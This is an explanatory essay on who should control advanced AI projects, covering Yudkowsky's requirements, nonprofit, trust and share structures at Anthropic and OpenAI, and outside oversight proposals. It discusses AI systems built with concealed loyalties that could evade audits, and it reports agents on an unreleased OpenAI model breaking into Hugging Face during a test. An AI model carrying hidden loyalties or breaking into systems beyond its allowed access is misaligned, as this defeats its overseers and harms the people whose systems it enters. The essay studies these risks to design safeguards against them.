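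Karnofsky's main objection was that the problem was too hard for Yudkowsky and a "self-crafted team". He thought it needed a large, decentralised field of excellent academics, and that a field can be good at criticism even when its individual members are not. Yudkowsky agreed that people have an incentive to criticise one another's theories, but he could not see how everyone could learn to build a Friendly AI without someone learning, years earlier, to build an unfriendly one. Muehlhauser made a related point about secrecy, which was that knowledge of how to make AI safe might help others build it unsafely.

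The outsiders also doubted Yudkowsky's way of judging talent. He said people who proposed designs for Friendly AI rarely looked for flaws in them. Amodei thought it circular to treat this as evidence of a rare skill, because all the examples came from the field whose importance was in dispute. Steinhardt told Yudkowsky that he seemed to judge others by whether they agreed with things he found obvious. Yudkowsky replied that he could understand why it looked that way from outside.

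Any founder who chooses his own colleagues can easily end up with people who share his mistakes as well as his aims. They will work hard with little supervision, as Besley and Ghatak's model predicts, but they may all miss the same fault.

### Yudkowsky's six requirements

Yudkowsky later listed what a good project would need, in answer to an AI researcher's question. He wrote the list in 2017, and it appeared as *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can. He graded each requirement from "token" to "adequate" and sometimes beyond. Four of the six cover secrecy, security, understanding and resources.

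| Requirement | Token | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Research closure: keeping discoveries inside the project | Staff can decline to publish, at some personal cost | Everyone agrees with secrecy, and people learn only what they need to know |
| Operational security: preventing theft | Strangers cannot wander through the building | Even major governments could not quietly steal the code by routine means, and all staff pass screening like that for a security clearance |
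| Alignment mindset: understanding how hard it is to make AI do what people intend | Some leaders vaguely grasp that AI will not automatically obey them | A technical lead who can invent new safety measures has almost unlimited influence |
| Resources: money, researchers and computing power | Enough to attract more donors and researchers | A two-year lead over everyone else |

The other two requirements concern the people in charge. Trustworthy command covers everyone with legal or practical control over the project's work, including any AGI already running. At the token level, the project only keeps this control from people who oppose the very idea of making AGI safe. A project does better if a contract gives control of the technology to researchers who understand the danger rather than to the board. At the adequate level, every board member also understands the danger, and the board accepts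 that the technical leaders may have prepared a way to erase the disks in case the board suddenly decides to release the AI to everyone.

An honest and unselfish person could fail Yudkowsky's test because of their beliefs about AI. One of his examples of an unsuitable commander is Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, who in Yudkowsky's account starts from generous moral views but goes wrong by expecting AGI to be friendly automatically. The erasure plan reverses the usual relationship between principal and agent, since the staff guard against the board. This protects the public if the staff have better judgment than the directors. If they don't, a few engineers can destroy the project's work and nobody can overrule them.

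The lowest level of commitment to the common good is similarly undemanding, and requires only that people in the project not openly praise the idea of becoming dictators. At the next level, they say explicitly that they want to benefit others, and they would release a cure for cancer if they had one and could. At the adequate level, they are committed in the long run to something like "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's term for what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. In the short run, their first priority is to avoid destroying humanity, and they hold back from some things that seem good to them. He says that neither a mission statement about moral humility nor a political balance between humble commanders and others is enough.

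He sets this standard so high because he expects the first AGI to leave its commanders with a veto over everyone else. In his scenario, its operators can barely run it safely, and it could not defend the world against an unrestrained superintelligence, so they must stop anyone else from building one. Watching other AGI projects closely enough would be so difficult that doing any further work on the original system would be simpler and safer. Every later use of such technology, including making people more intelligent or building a better AI, would then need the commanders' permission. If they had bad values, humanity could permanently lose most of what the future might have held.

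The argument depends on one project getting far enough ahead to stop all the others. If it is right, choosing the wrong commanders would also be a permanent mistake. Yudkowsky did not think existing governments could solve this. He advised against even trying to create a single worldwide project, because he saw no way to put it under trustworthy command.

Someone also has to recognise the right people. Yudkowsky argued that ordinarily cautious people may be unable to tell who has the deeper caution the work requires. He thought a new project would in practice have to trust him or his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, though he allowed that the researcher Paul Christiano might also do. Steinhardt's 2013 complaint applies more strongly here, because an outsider cannot easily tell a rare expert from someone who is confident but wrong. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's list, a commenter who spoke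 for MIRI's thinking wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares felt their past research on making AI safe had failed. MIRI therefore never found out how the people it chose would behave if they controlled a superintelligence.

### Small teams and large ones

Safe Superintelligence Inc. is a more recent attempt to build superintelligence with a small, carefully chosen group. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said that a safe superintelligence would be the company's only product, and that its business model would protect the work from short-term commercial pressure. With nothing to sell yet, the company has no sales targets to distract its researchers from safety, but it does have investors, who valued it at about $32 billion in 2025. That summer Gross left for Meta, which had reportedly tried to buy the company, and Sutskever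 became chief executive. In November 2025, when the company had raised about $3 billion and released no product, Sutskever said in an interview that the plan to go straight to superintelligence might change, and that he saw value in letting the world experience powerful AI along the way.

An old objection to small teams is that a few friends can conspire more easily than a hundred strangers. Suppose a leader wants to seize the project's AI, and the plot fails if anyone he approaches reports him. If he needs four friends, each with a 5 percent chance of reporting him, the plot has about an 81 percent chance of staying secret. If he needs a hundred strangers, each with a 20 percent chance, it will almost certainly be reported. Selecting people for shared aims and loyalty makes the first case more likely. Unselfish people could also seize control, believing that their rivals would otherwise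 destroy the world.

A large staff prevents a leader's plot only if he needs many of them to carry it out. If three engineers control the system, he has to win over only those three, even in a company of a thousand. If they are strangers to him and each has a 20 percent chance of reporting him, he would succeed about half the time.

Defenders of small teams reply that large groups leak. If each person has a 1 percent chance of leaking the code in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 percent with ten people, 63 percent with a hundred, and close to certain with a thousand. Yudkowsky expected a period of at least a year in which a leak of the code would lead to disaster, because others could remove its safety measures and run it at full power. He also thought a merged project is only as secure as its weaker half, since a group that screens its staff carefully could end up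 working with people who had only signed confidentiality agreements. To get a serious project out of OpenAI, he would have started a new organisation with the researchers who could pass screening. But a reader of his list pointed out that researchers can leave even a secretive and secure team to join or found a competitor.

Large groups also drift from their original purpose, even when nobody decides to abandon it. People who share a mission are scarce, so a project that hires quickly will probably accept some who share it less. In Besley and Ghatak's model, if the value a typical worker puts on success falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the best bonus rises from 0.15 to 0.25, and more of the effort comes from pay. This drift does more damage in a large team, which depends more on altruism.

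Whether a small or a large group is safer depends partly on how many people it takes to do the harm. One person can leak the code, but seizing the system may take several. A project could keep its most dangerous knowledge within a small group and require many people outside that group to approve any use of the system. It would then rely on those outsiders' power to refuse, as well as on the character of the people it had chosen.

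## The view that ownership and control rights should bind the group

Outsiders can refuse only if someone has given them the right to, in a form that the project's leaders cannot quietly withdraw. Some people therefore think the power to make the most important decisions should belong to an office that outlasts its holder, and that the holder should not profit from the decision. They think choosing good staff, however carefully, is the wrong place to start, because motives change and leaders leave. A founder who turns down a fortune at thirty may feel differently at forty, with a rival close behind and shares worth billions. And if each of seven founders has a 5 percent chance of leaving in any year, the chance that all seven are still there after ten years is about 3 percent.

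The theory behind this view starts from incomplete contracts. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), Grossman and Hart defined ownership as the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open. If a system passes every test in the contract but researchers still doubt it, a control right determines who decides what to do about their doubts, though it doesn't establish whether they are correct. That right can be given to someone other than the person with the most to gain from launching.

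### Barring owners from taking profits

A builder who saves money by doing poor work behind the plaster keeps the savings. *Not-for-Profit Entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) studies businesses whose owners cannot keep all of such savings. A nonprofit may make a surplus but may not pay it out to the people who control the nonprofit. They can still spend it on large offices or easier work for themselves, but a dollar spent that way is worth less to them than a dollar in cash. They therefore gain less by cutting quality that nobody can see.

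Suppose the owner of a nursing home chooses a quality of care, q, which costs him q²/2. Families cannot see the quality before they pay, but they correctly predict it from his incentives and pay a price equal to it. Once he has their money, he can save by cutting quality. For each unit of quality he withholds below the full level, q = 1, he feels guilt equivalent to losing 0.3. In an ordinary firm he keeps every saving, so he cuts until the last unit saves him only 0.3, which happens at q = 0.3. In a nonprofit where the surplus is worth half as much to him, he stops at q = 0.6.

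| | Quality and price | Surplus after costs | Worth of the surplus to him | Guilt | What he is left with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary firm | 0.3 | 0.255 | 0.255 | 0.21 | 0.045 |
| Nonprofit | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

The owner is better off running the nonprofit, even though he cares about money as much as before, because families pay more to someone with less reason to cheat them. Glaeser and Shleifer also used this reasoning to explain why donors prefer nonprofits. The owner of an ordinary firm would keep more of an unrestricted gift for himself.

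The result changes when customers will pay a lot regardless of quality. If families would pay an extra 1 even for terrible care, the owner would get 1.045 from the firm and only 0.59 from the nonprofit, so he would choose the firm. In this example, any extra payment above 0.09 is enough to make him switch. People who expect superintelligence to bring enormous profits are in much the same position. Their customers would also bear only a small part of the harm from a careless launch, which gives those customers little reason to pay more for caution. A founder who gives up the profits anyway probably has some other motive, such as the mission itself or a need for donations.

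Barring profits also only strengthens a conscience that already exists, so an owner who felt no guilt would provide no quality in either kind of organization. The bar applies to money but not to power. The leader in the rush-or-delay example valued winning at 100 and a rival's success at 20. If half of that gap came from money and a nonprofit removed that half, he would value winning at 60 and still rush.

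Nursing homes provide some evidence. In *Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes*, Comondore and colleagues (2009) reviewed 82 studies. All statistically significant comparisons favored nonprofit homes in 40 studies and for-profit homes in three, while the remaining studies were mixed. This pattern is what the theory predicts, but nonprofits may also attract different staff and residents, so the rule on profits may not explain the whole difference.

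### Four legal devices and who can enforce them

A nonprofit can hold the right to elect a company's board. The nonprofit's directors owe their duty to its charitable purpose. A state attorney general can take them to court if they breach that duty, but donors and members of the public usually cannot. An attorney general can often tell when directors have sold a charity's assets too cheaply, but would struggle to prove that they approved an AI system a month too early.

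Charitable foundations control several large Danish companies, including Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk. Thomsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, found that foundation-owned companies survive longer than others, borrow less and replace their managers less often. Their longer survival supports the claim that this kind of control outlasts individuals. The lower turnover of managers could reflect patience or weak supervision.

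**Capped returns.** When OpenAI took outside investment in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. A cap can make investors more cautious, but only if a careful plan would earn them close to the cap. Suppose a group of investors can receive at most $100 billion. A careful plan would certainly earn them that much, while a hasty one has a 90 percent chance of earning $1 trillion and a 10 percent chance of earning nothing. Without the cap, they would prefer the hasty plan, which is worth $900 billion on average. With the cap, it is worth only $90 billion to them, so they prefer the careful plan. If the careful plan would earn only $50 billion, they would choose the hasty one even with the cap.

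The nonprofit can enforce a profit cap against the company and its investors, because the contract entitles the nonprofit to the excess. The public is not a party to the contract. The parties can also agree to change the contract, and OpenAI dropped its cap in its 2025 restructuring.

**The public benefit corporation.** Shareholders might sue the directors of an ordinary company for giving up profits for strangers' safety. A public benefit corporation largely protects its directors from such suits, because the law requires them to consider more than profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, lists three things the company must balance under Delaware law: shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's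 long-term benefit.

Only shareholders can sue the directors for failing to strike this balance. In a listed company, they must hold either 2 percent of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, that is about 24,000 shares, so a modest charity could buy enough to sue. Winning would be hard, because Delaware law protects directors who are informed and have no personal interest in a decision, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. The corporate form therefore does little to make directors careful, though it allows them to be.

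A company can also create a share that carries the right to elect directors but no right to profits, and give that share to a trust. The trustees can replace directors who don't follow their wishes, but they can control the executives only through the directors.

It is less clear who can enforce anything against the trustees. An ordinary trust has beneficiaries who can sue, but a purpose trust serves an aim instead. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* quotes a 2023 description of Anthropic's trust as a purpose trust under Delaware common law. Anthropic said that year that the company itself could enforce the trust agreement, as could groups of shareholders who had held enough stock for long enough, so the trustees are supervised partly by the company they oversee.

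### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic combines two of these devices, a public benefit corporation and a trust, and adds a special share for its founders. This design is now in force at a listed company, whose shares began trading on November 19, 2026. According to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), the offering raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous IPO.

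The company has five classes of stock, which separate the right to profits from the right to decide.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
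| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1 percent of general votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The holder of the single Class T share elects four of the seven directors, as The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports. The holder of the single Class F share has 50.1% of the vote on the other three directors and on any other question that goes to shareholders generally, enough to defeat the Class A holders even if they all vote the same way.

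Suppose the trustees believe that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, is about to launch a dangerous system. They cannot dismiss him themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They would first have to persuade the four Class T directors to act, or remove those who refused and elect others. The four could then outvote the other three and dismiss him. The founders could not use their 50.1 percent to save him, because the Class F share has no vote on the Class T directors.

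That sequence depends on all four directors being in place and agreeing. Shortly before the prospectus appeared, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, reported that one of the trust's four board seats was vacant. That left three trust directors and three others, two of them Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Under the rules at the time, the chief executive broke any tie. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that one of the trust's seats remains "trickier" than the rest under the new structure. The trust has a majority of only one seat, so a complication with one director could end that majority.

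The trustees also have to find out about the danger in time. They do not run the company day to day, so they would probably learn of a rushed safety check secondhand, perhaps from the people who rushed it.

Each continuing founder has one vote within the founders' company, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Any four of the seven can therefore decide how to cast the 50.1 percent. If the founders cannot agree, the Class F share votes in proportion to everyone else's, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). If the other shareholders split 60 to 40 on a merger, the founders' share would split the same way, and the other shareholders' majority would win.

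Some decisions require both groups to agree. In Delaware, a merger generally needs approval from both the board and the shareholders, so the trust's directors and the founders could each block a merger that the other group wanted. This makes it hard for a rival to buy Anthropic against the wishes of either group. The requirement does less to stop a dangerous launch, which would not normally need a shareholder vote.

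Investors without votes can still put pressure on a company through its funding. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Amazon's stake cannot exceed 12 percent, but also that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. A director who votes for a long delay may have to explain how the company will replace that money.

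Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's cash and short-term investments at $131.8 billion at the end of September, nearly twice the first year's commitments even before the listing. So the board could afford to pause for some months. A slowdown lasting years would probably require new terms from suppliers or much more money from investors.

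### Choosing trustees and losing founders

Anthropic chose the first trustees. Since then, the trustees have elected their own successors to one-year terms, and neither the public nor ordinary shareholders have a say. When a term ends, the other trustees can replace a member who has become too friendly with management, but they can also replace one who annoys them by objecting too often.

The trust is intended to have five members with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and none should have a financial interest in the company. In 2026, Anthropic announced Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, as a member. To thezvi, the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Yudkowsky would presumably object too, since he wanted everyone in command to understand the technical danger. But a former central banker knows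 what it is like to make unpopular decisions under political pressure, and technical experts can advise him on that danger.

The trust's independence also depends on who can change its terms. Under the charter in force before the listing, converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required both the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of shares. loops found nothing in that charter that let other shareholders override the trust, and presumed that any such mechanism was in the trust agreement, which was not public. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it described a "failsafe" that let sufficiently large majorities of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' agreement.

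On thezvi's reading of the 2026 prospectus, the founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust. Employees vote on special matters through Class E, and each employee's number of votes depends almost entirely on how many shares he has pledged to charity. This gives more weight to people who will keep less of the money. But they still work for the chief executive, and they may want the company to prosper so that their chosen charities benefit. If this reading is right, the trust restrains the founders only as long as employees would side with it.

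There are good reasons to have some way of overruling trustees. They could turn out to be foolish or corrupt, and a trust that nobody could correct would itself be a small group with unchecked power. But it is hard to find someone to correct them who is not also someone they are meant to restrain, such as shareholders, who want returns, or founders, who want to keep their positions. A court or public regulator would be more independent, but would know much less about the company.

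The founders' control has no expiry date, but it ends once enough of them have left, and the Class E shares expire with it. Until then, each departure concentrates the votes among the founders who remain. If two of the seven left and the shares were still in force, three of the remaining five could cast the 50.1 percent. If only four remained, a two-two split would leave the decision to the other shareholders.

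After the founders' share goes, only the trust's four directors would have fixed control. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic would then move to a staggered board, on which only some directors come up for election each year. A hostile buyer would need to win several annual elections to replace all the shareholder-elected directors, and the trust's directors would still hold a majority. The case for control rights is strongest at this stage, because the people in charge would no longer be those whom anyone originally chose to trust.

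### What the OpenAI Foundation can do

OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, but a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. The Foundation's current rights date from the 2025 restructuring. It alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them at any time. Its Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk and can even stop the release of a system. On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

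Delaware's attorney general set out these terms in a statement of no objection to the restructuring, and California's attorney general reached a separate agreement with OpenAI. Both can therefore hold the Foundation to its charitable purpose, and the Delaware attorney general is also entitled to advance notice of significant changes in governance.

| | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
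| Directors it elects | Four of seven | All |
| Stake in the company's profits | None | About 26 percent at the start, and possibly more later |
| Same people as the company's board? | No | Almost entirely, at the start |
| Power over a launch | Only through the directors | Its safety committee can stop one |
| Who can enforce its duties | The company and some shareholders, on Anthropic's 2023 account | State attorneys general |

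On paper, the Foundation has more power. It elects the whole board, so it does not depend on a one-seat majority, and its safety committee can block a release without dismissing anyone. It also answers to officials who have no stake in OpenAI's profits.

Its weakness is that the principal and the agent are mostly the same people. When the restructuring took effect, every member of the Foundation's board, including Sam Altman, the chief executive, also sat on the company's board, except Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. A director who approved a launch for the company is unlikely to overturn it for the charity. Delaware's terms gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who did not also serve the company. Two independent directors can question decisions, but they cannot outvote the rest of a board of eight.

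The Foundation also gains from the company's success. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring, so a delay that cut the company's value by a tenth would have cost it $13 billion that it could have given to good causes. Its directors might sincerely see that as a reason not to delay. Anthropic's trust has no claim on profits and so lacks this reason, which makes it closer to the disinterested outsider that Holmström's remedy required.

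Neither arrangement guarantees that a board can use its powers against a popular chief executive, as OpenAI's directors discovered in 2023.

### Do these designs protect insiders from everyone else?

Critics see arrangements like Anthropic's as a familiar way for founders to keep control after selling shares to the public. In *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Fortune's Lichtenberg (2026) compares Anthropic's structure to those that keep Zuckerberg and Musk in charge of their companies, and to that of the New York Times, whose controlling family elects most of the board. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* objects that as few as four people can control the vote, and that public shareholders must take the founders' fitness on faith.

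Anthropic concedes part of this in its prospectus. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, which draws on CNBC's report, the company warns that the structure could make it harder to carry out an unwanted merger or remove directors, and that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders.

There is also evidence that outside shareholders tend to lose from such structures. *Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) studied American companies with two classes of shares and found that a company was worth less when insiders held more of the votes, and worth more when they held more of the rights to profits. But a company that sacrificed profits for safety would score poorly on this measure even if its insiders were doing exactly what they had promised.

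The prospectus's drafting history gives the critics a better argument. The Legal 500 compared the confidential drafts and found that the first had no founders' share, which Anthropic added in a later one. The trust had existed since 2023, so the founders' 50.1 percent was not part of the original plan for keeping the company to its mission. Anthropic introduced it while preparing to sell shares to the public.

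The founders also have a large financial stake. Each holds more than 240 million Class A shares, including some options, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. Even if they give away 80 percent, as they have pledged, each would keep about $4 billion.

Anthropic replies that somebody has to hold these votes, and that giving them to ordinary shareholders would be worse because the company would face pressure to put returns first. It acknowledges that its structure may lead to decisions that hurt shareholders in the short, medium or long term. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* quotes the company as saying the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The votes are also spread over seven people, whereas Musk and Zuckerberg each dominate a company alone. The founders cannot use their votes to choose the trust's directors.

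This is a good answer to the shareholders, who knew the terms before they bought and could pay less for shares with so little influence. It is a weaker answer to the public, which bought nothing and has no vote. The founders' share protects founders from investors whether the founders are careful or impatient, so it makes the company safer only if they are more cautious than the shareholders they outvote. Because the evidence for that is the founders' character, the design still partly relies on the trust in particular people that it was meant to replace.

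The trust is different because its decision-makers do not profit from their decisions. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as adding, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." thezvi had read the prospectus as saying that the company would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. If Amodei broke his promise, the trust's four directors could dismiss him, but anyone else who thought he had broken it would have to persuade them.

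## The view that no small group should hold such power unchecked

The four directors who could dismiss Amodei were appointed by trustees who choose their own successors. Some people would object to that arrangement even if every director and trustee were admirable, because outsiders can't be sure of insiders' motives and insiders can often rewrite their own rules. For example, OpenAI and its investors agreed to drop the cap on profits, and Anthropic's founders and employees may together be able to overrule its trust. On this view, the public can rely on a check only if it comes from people whom the group does not appoint, pay or dismiss.

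The argument holds even if most insiders are good. Suppose five projects could each build a superintelligence, and each has a 95 percent chance of having a leader who would never abuse it. The chance that none of the five leaders would abuse it is only about 77 percent. An outside check covers all five, so nobody has to work out beforehand which leader would. It would also restrain a well-meaning leader who had convinced himself that he could trust nobody else with the technology.

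### How a few people could stop needing everyone else

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make a detailed version of this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research nonprofit Forethought. They start from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and workers to keep the economy running, and any of these people can refuse. AI far more capable than anything available in 2025 could make their refusal ineffective. They think the people most likely to exploit this are the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, who could do so even in an established democracy.

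One danger is that AI systems replace staff and obey only the person in charge. An employee who refuses an illegal order creates an agency problem for his boss but protects everyone else. A workforce that never refused would therefore solve the leader's principal-agent problem and make the public's much worse. Leaders have ordinary reasons to want obedient systems, such as productivity, even if they have no plans to seize power. It is also hard to specify what a system should do instead of always obeying, because laws, ethical norms and instructions often conflict, and in a constitutional crisis the authorities may disagree about what is legal.

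An AI system could also have a concealed loyalty, appearing to serve a company or a government while working for someone else. Forethought thinks an executive at a leading AI project is the person most likely to arrange this. In 2025, secretly giving a prominent system such a loyalty would have been very difficult because it would have taken a lot of technical work. That protection weakens once AI systems do most of the development. Methods of detection should improve too, but outside auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are examining, or too little access to it.

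A few people might also be the only ones able to use the most powerful systems. Fewer companies can afford to compete as costs rise, and companies use new systems internally for months before releasing them. Within a company, employees may lose access to dangerous capabilities for good safety reasons while the chief executive keeps his. If everyone had these capabilities, people could keep one another in check, so the danger comes from the gap in capabilities between the leader and everyone else. A large enough gap would also make a concealed loyalty harder for outsiders to find.

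Nobody has carried out such a coup, so the evidence is indirect. Forethought points out that coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Replacing the soldiers would plausibly remove much of this protection. It is much harder to know how many leaders would take advantage of that.

### What the proposed checks would change

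Suppose a leader values seizing control at 100, staying honest at 60 and getting caught at 0. He will try to seize control if he thinks his chance of success is above 60 percent. A security team that reports to him hardly lowers that chance, because he can replace its members. An outsider with a 30 percent chance of catching him lowers it to 70 percent, and he still tries. A second outsider with the same chance, working independently, lowers it to 49 percent, and he stays honest. But if both outsiders rely on the same documents from him, the second may add nothing.

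Forethought proposes rules that would forbid AI systems to help with a coup or to build hidden loyalties into other systems. The rules would deprive the leader of the help that is easiest to get, by giving AI systems something like a soldier's duty to refuse an unlawful order. Several independent groups would test whether the systems follow the rules.

Auditing AI systems for concealed loyalties raises the chance of catching a leader who plants them. Auditors would examine the systems, their training data and the training code. Forethought also wants security that even senior executives cannot bypass. A leader who cannot use an unrestricted system alone still needs colleagues' cooperation, and one of them may report him.

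Disclosure reduces the information asymmetry. If a company tells outsiders what its systems can do, how it intends them to behave and how it is using its computing power, a large secret effort is harder to conceal. Giving several independent parties access to the strongest capabilities goes further, because even an undetected attempt is then less likely to work. If others with comparable AI could defeat half of such attempts, the chance of success for the leader who faced only one outsider would fall from 70 percent to 35 percent, so he would stay honest.

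Governments can make these measures a condition of buying a company's products. A company that refused would lose sales immediately, at a time when the loss could still affect its leader. Forethought also recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. It recommends having technical experts in the legislature as well as the executive, since a head of state is one of the people to guard against. For the same reason, it advises governments not to merge AI development into one central project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

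A leader powerful enough to attempt a coup might remove these safeguards first. Forethought accepts that this is a real risk but replies that he could not remove some of them alone, such as government oversight. He also might never plan a coup without a clear opportunity. And every leader has a reason to support the safeguards while he does not know who will end up ahead, because he could be the victim of someone else's coup. That reason weakens once a leader sees that his own project is winning, so the safeguards are probably easiest to agree on early.

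### The case against building AGI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that outsiders cannot check a system they don't know exists. He expected that a company that built AGI would by default hide it for months while using it to build stronger systems. Only the leadership and a few teams would know what the newest systems could do. He thought this secrecy would make losing control of AI more likely, because a handful of insiders would have to find problems that a whole scientific community could have looked for. He thought it would also concentrate power in the same few people.

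If ten safety researchers inside a company each have a 5 percent chance of noticing a particular fault, the chance that at least one notices it is about 40 percent. With a hundred researchers, most of them outside the company, the chance is over 99 percent. The gain would be smaller if they all shared a mistaken assumption, but outsiders are less likely than close colleagues to share one.

MIRI and Yudkowsky wanted discoveries to stay inside the project because they feared leaks, which become more likely with every person who has the code. But researchers can look for many faults without a copy of it. A company can announce that a system exists, publish what it can do and let outsiders test it on the company's own computers, while keeping secret how it built the system. Rivals would still learn what is possible, and some might speed up. But Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities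 make restraint harder to sustain, so disclosure might also lead some rivals to slow down.

In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, during one of OpenAI's internal tests. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the test used an unreleased model. Rules that apply only when a company sells a product would have taken effect too late to prevent the break-in.

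### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, cited the break-in as one reason the industry should slow down. His first proposal was that every leading AI company should host embedded evaluators, outsiders with ongoing access much like an employee's. They would verify that the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training methods and the finished systems. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Such people could check a company's claims "at the level of nuts and bolts", as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him. Anthropic committed to the idea without waiting for its rivals, and Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI would adopt it too.

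By mid-October, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had desks at Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can object to these publicly without revealing what they cover. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the evaluators must not own shares in Anthropic or depend on it financially.

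Other evaluators have weaker rights. In the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, they investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier, although Anthropic says it will consider giving it more access. The need for approval could badly mislead readers. If half of all reviews found a serious fault and a company blocked four out of five of those, five out of six published reviews would be favorable.

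Anthropic concedes that the comparison with banks is imperfect. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, but Anthropic made its commitment voluntarily and could presumably withdraw it with some damage to its reputation.

### The White House accord and the audit laws

More companies have signed the White House accord of September 29, 2026. The signatories were President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out its four layers of oversight:

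- technical and operational controls on the company's AI systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the others

Only the external auditor comes from outside the company, and the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor sets a single method of testing. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is also voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". But the signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, according to a passage quoted in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The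 Western Journal, 2026).

On December 3, the White House announced dates for some of these steps. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also "will aim" to have the board committees meet by January 31. The deadlines make it easier to see when a company has failed to act, but the accord is voluntary and gives nobody the power to punish that company.

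Illinois SB 315, which provides for annual independent audits from 2028, would have more force than a voluntary promise, because a company cannot drop a legal duty when a rival breaks its promises. The Decoder notes that Anthropic backed the bill. The bill's weakness is that the audits start late. Amodei worried in September 2026 that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, which would be before the first audit.

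Congress could also weaken the Illinois audits. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in third-party auditing. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline on November 19 that would instead let more protective state laws stand. A week later, no new bill text had followed.

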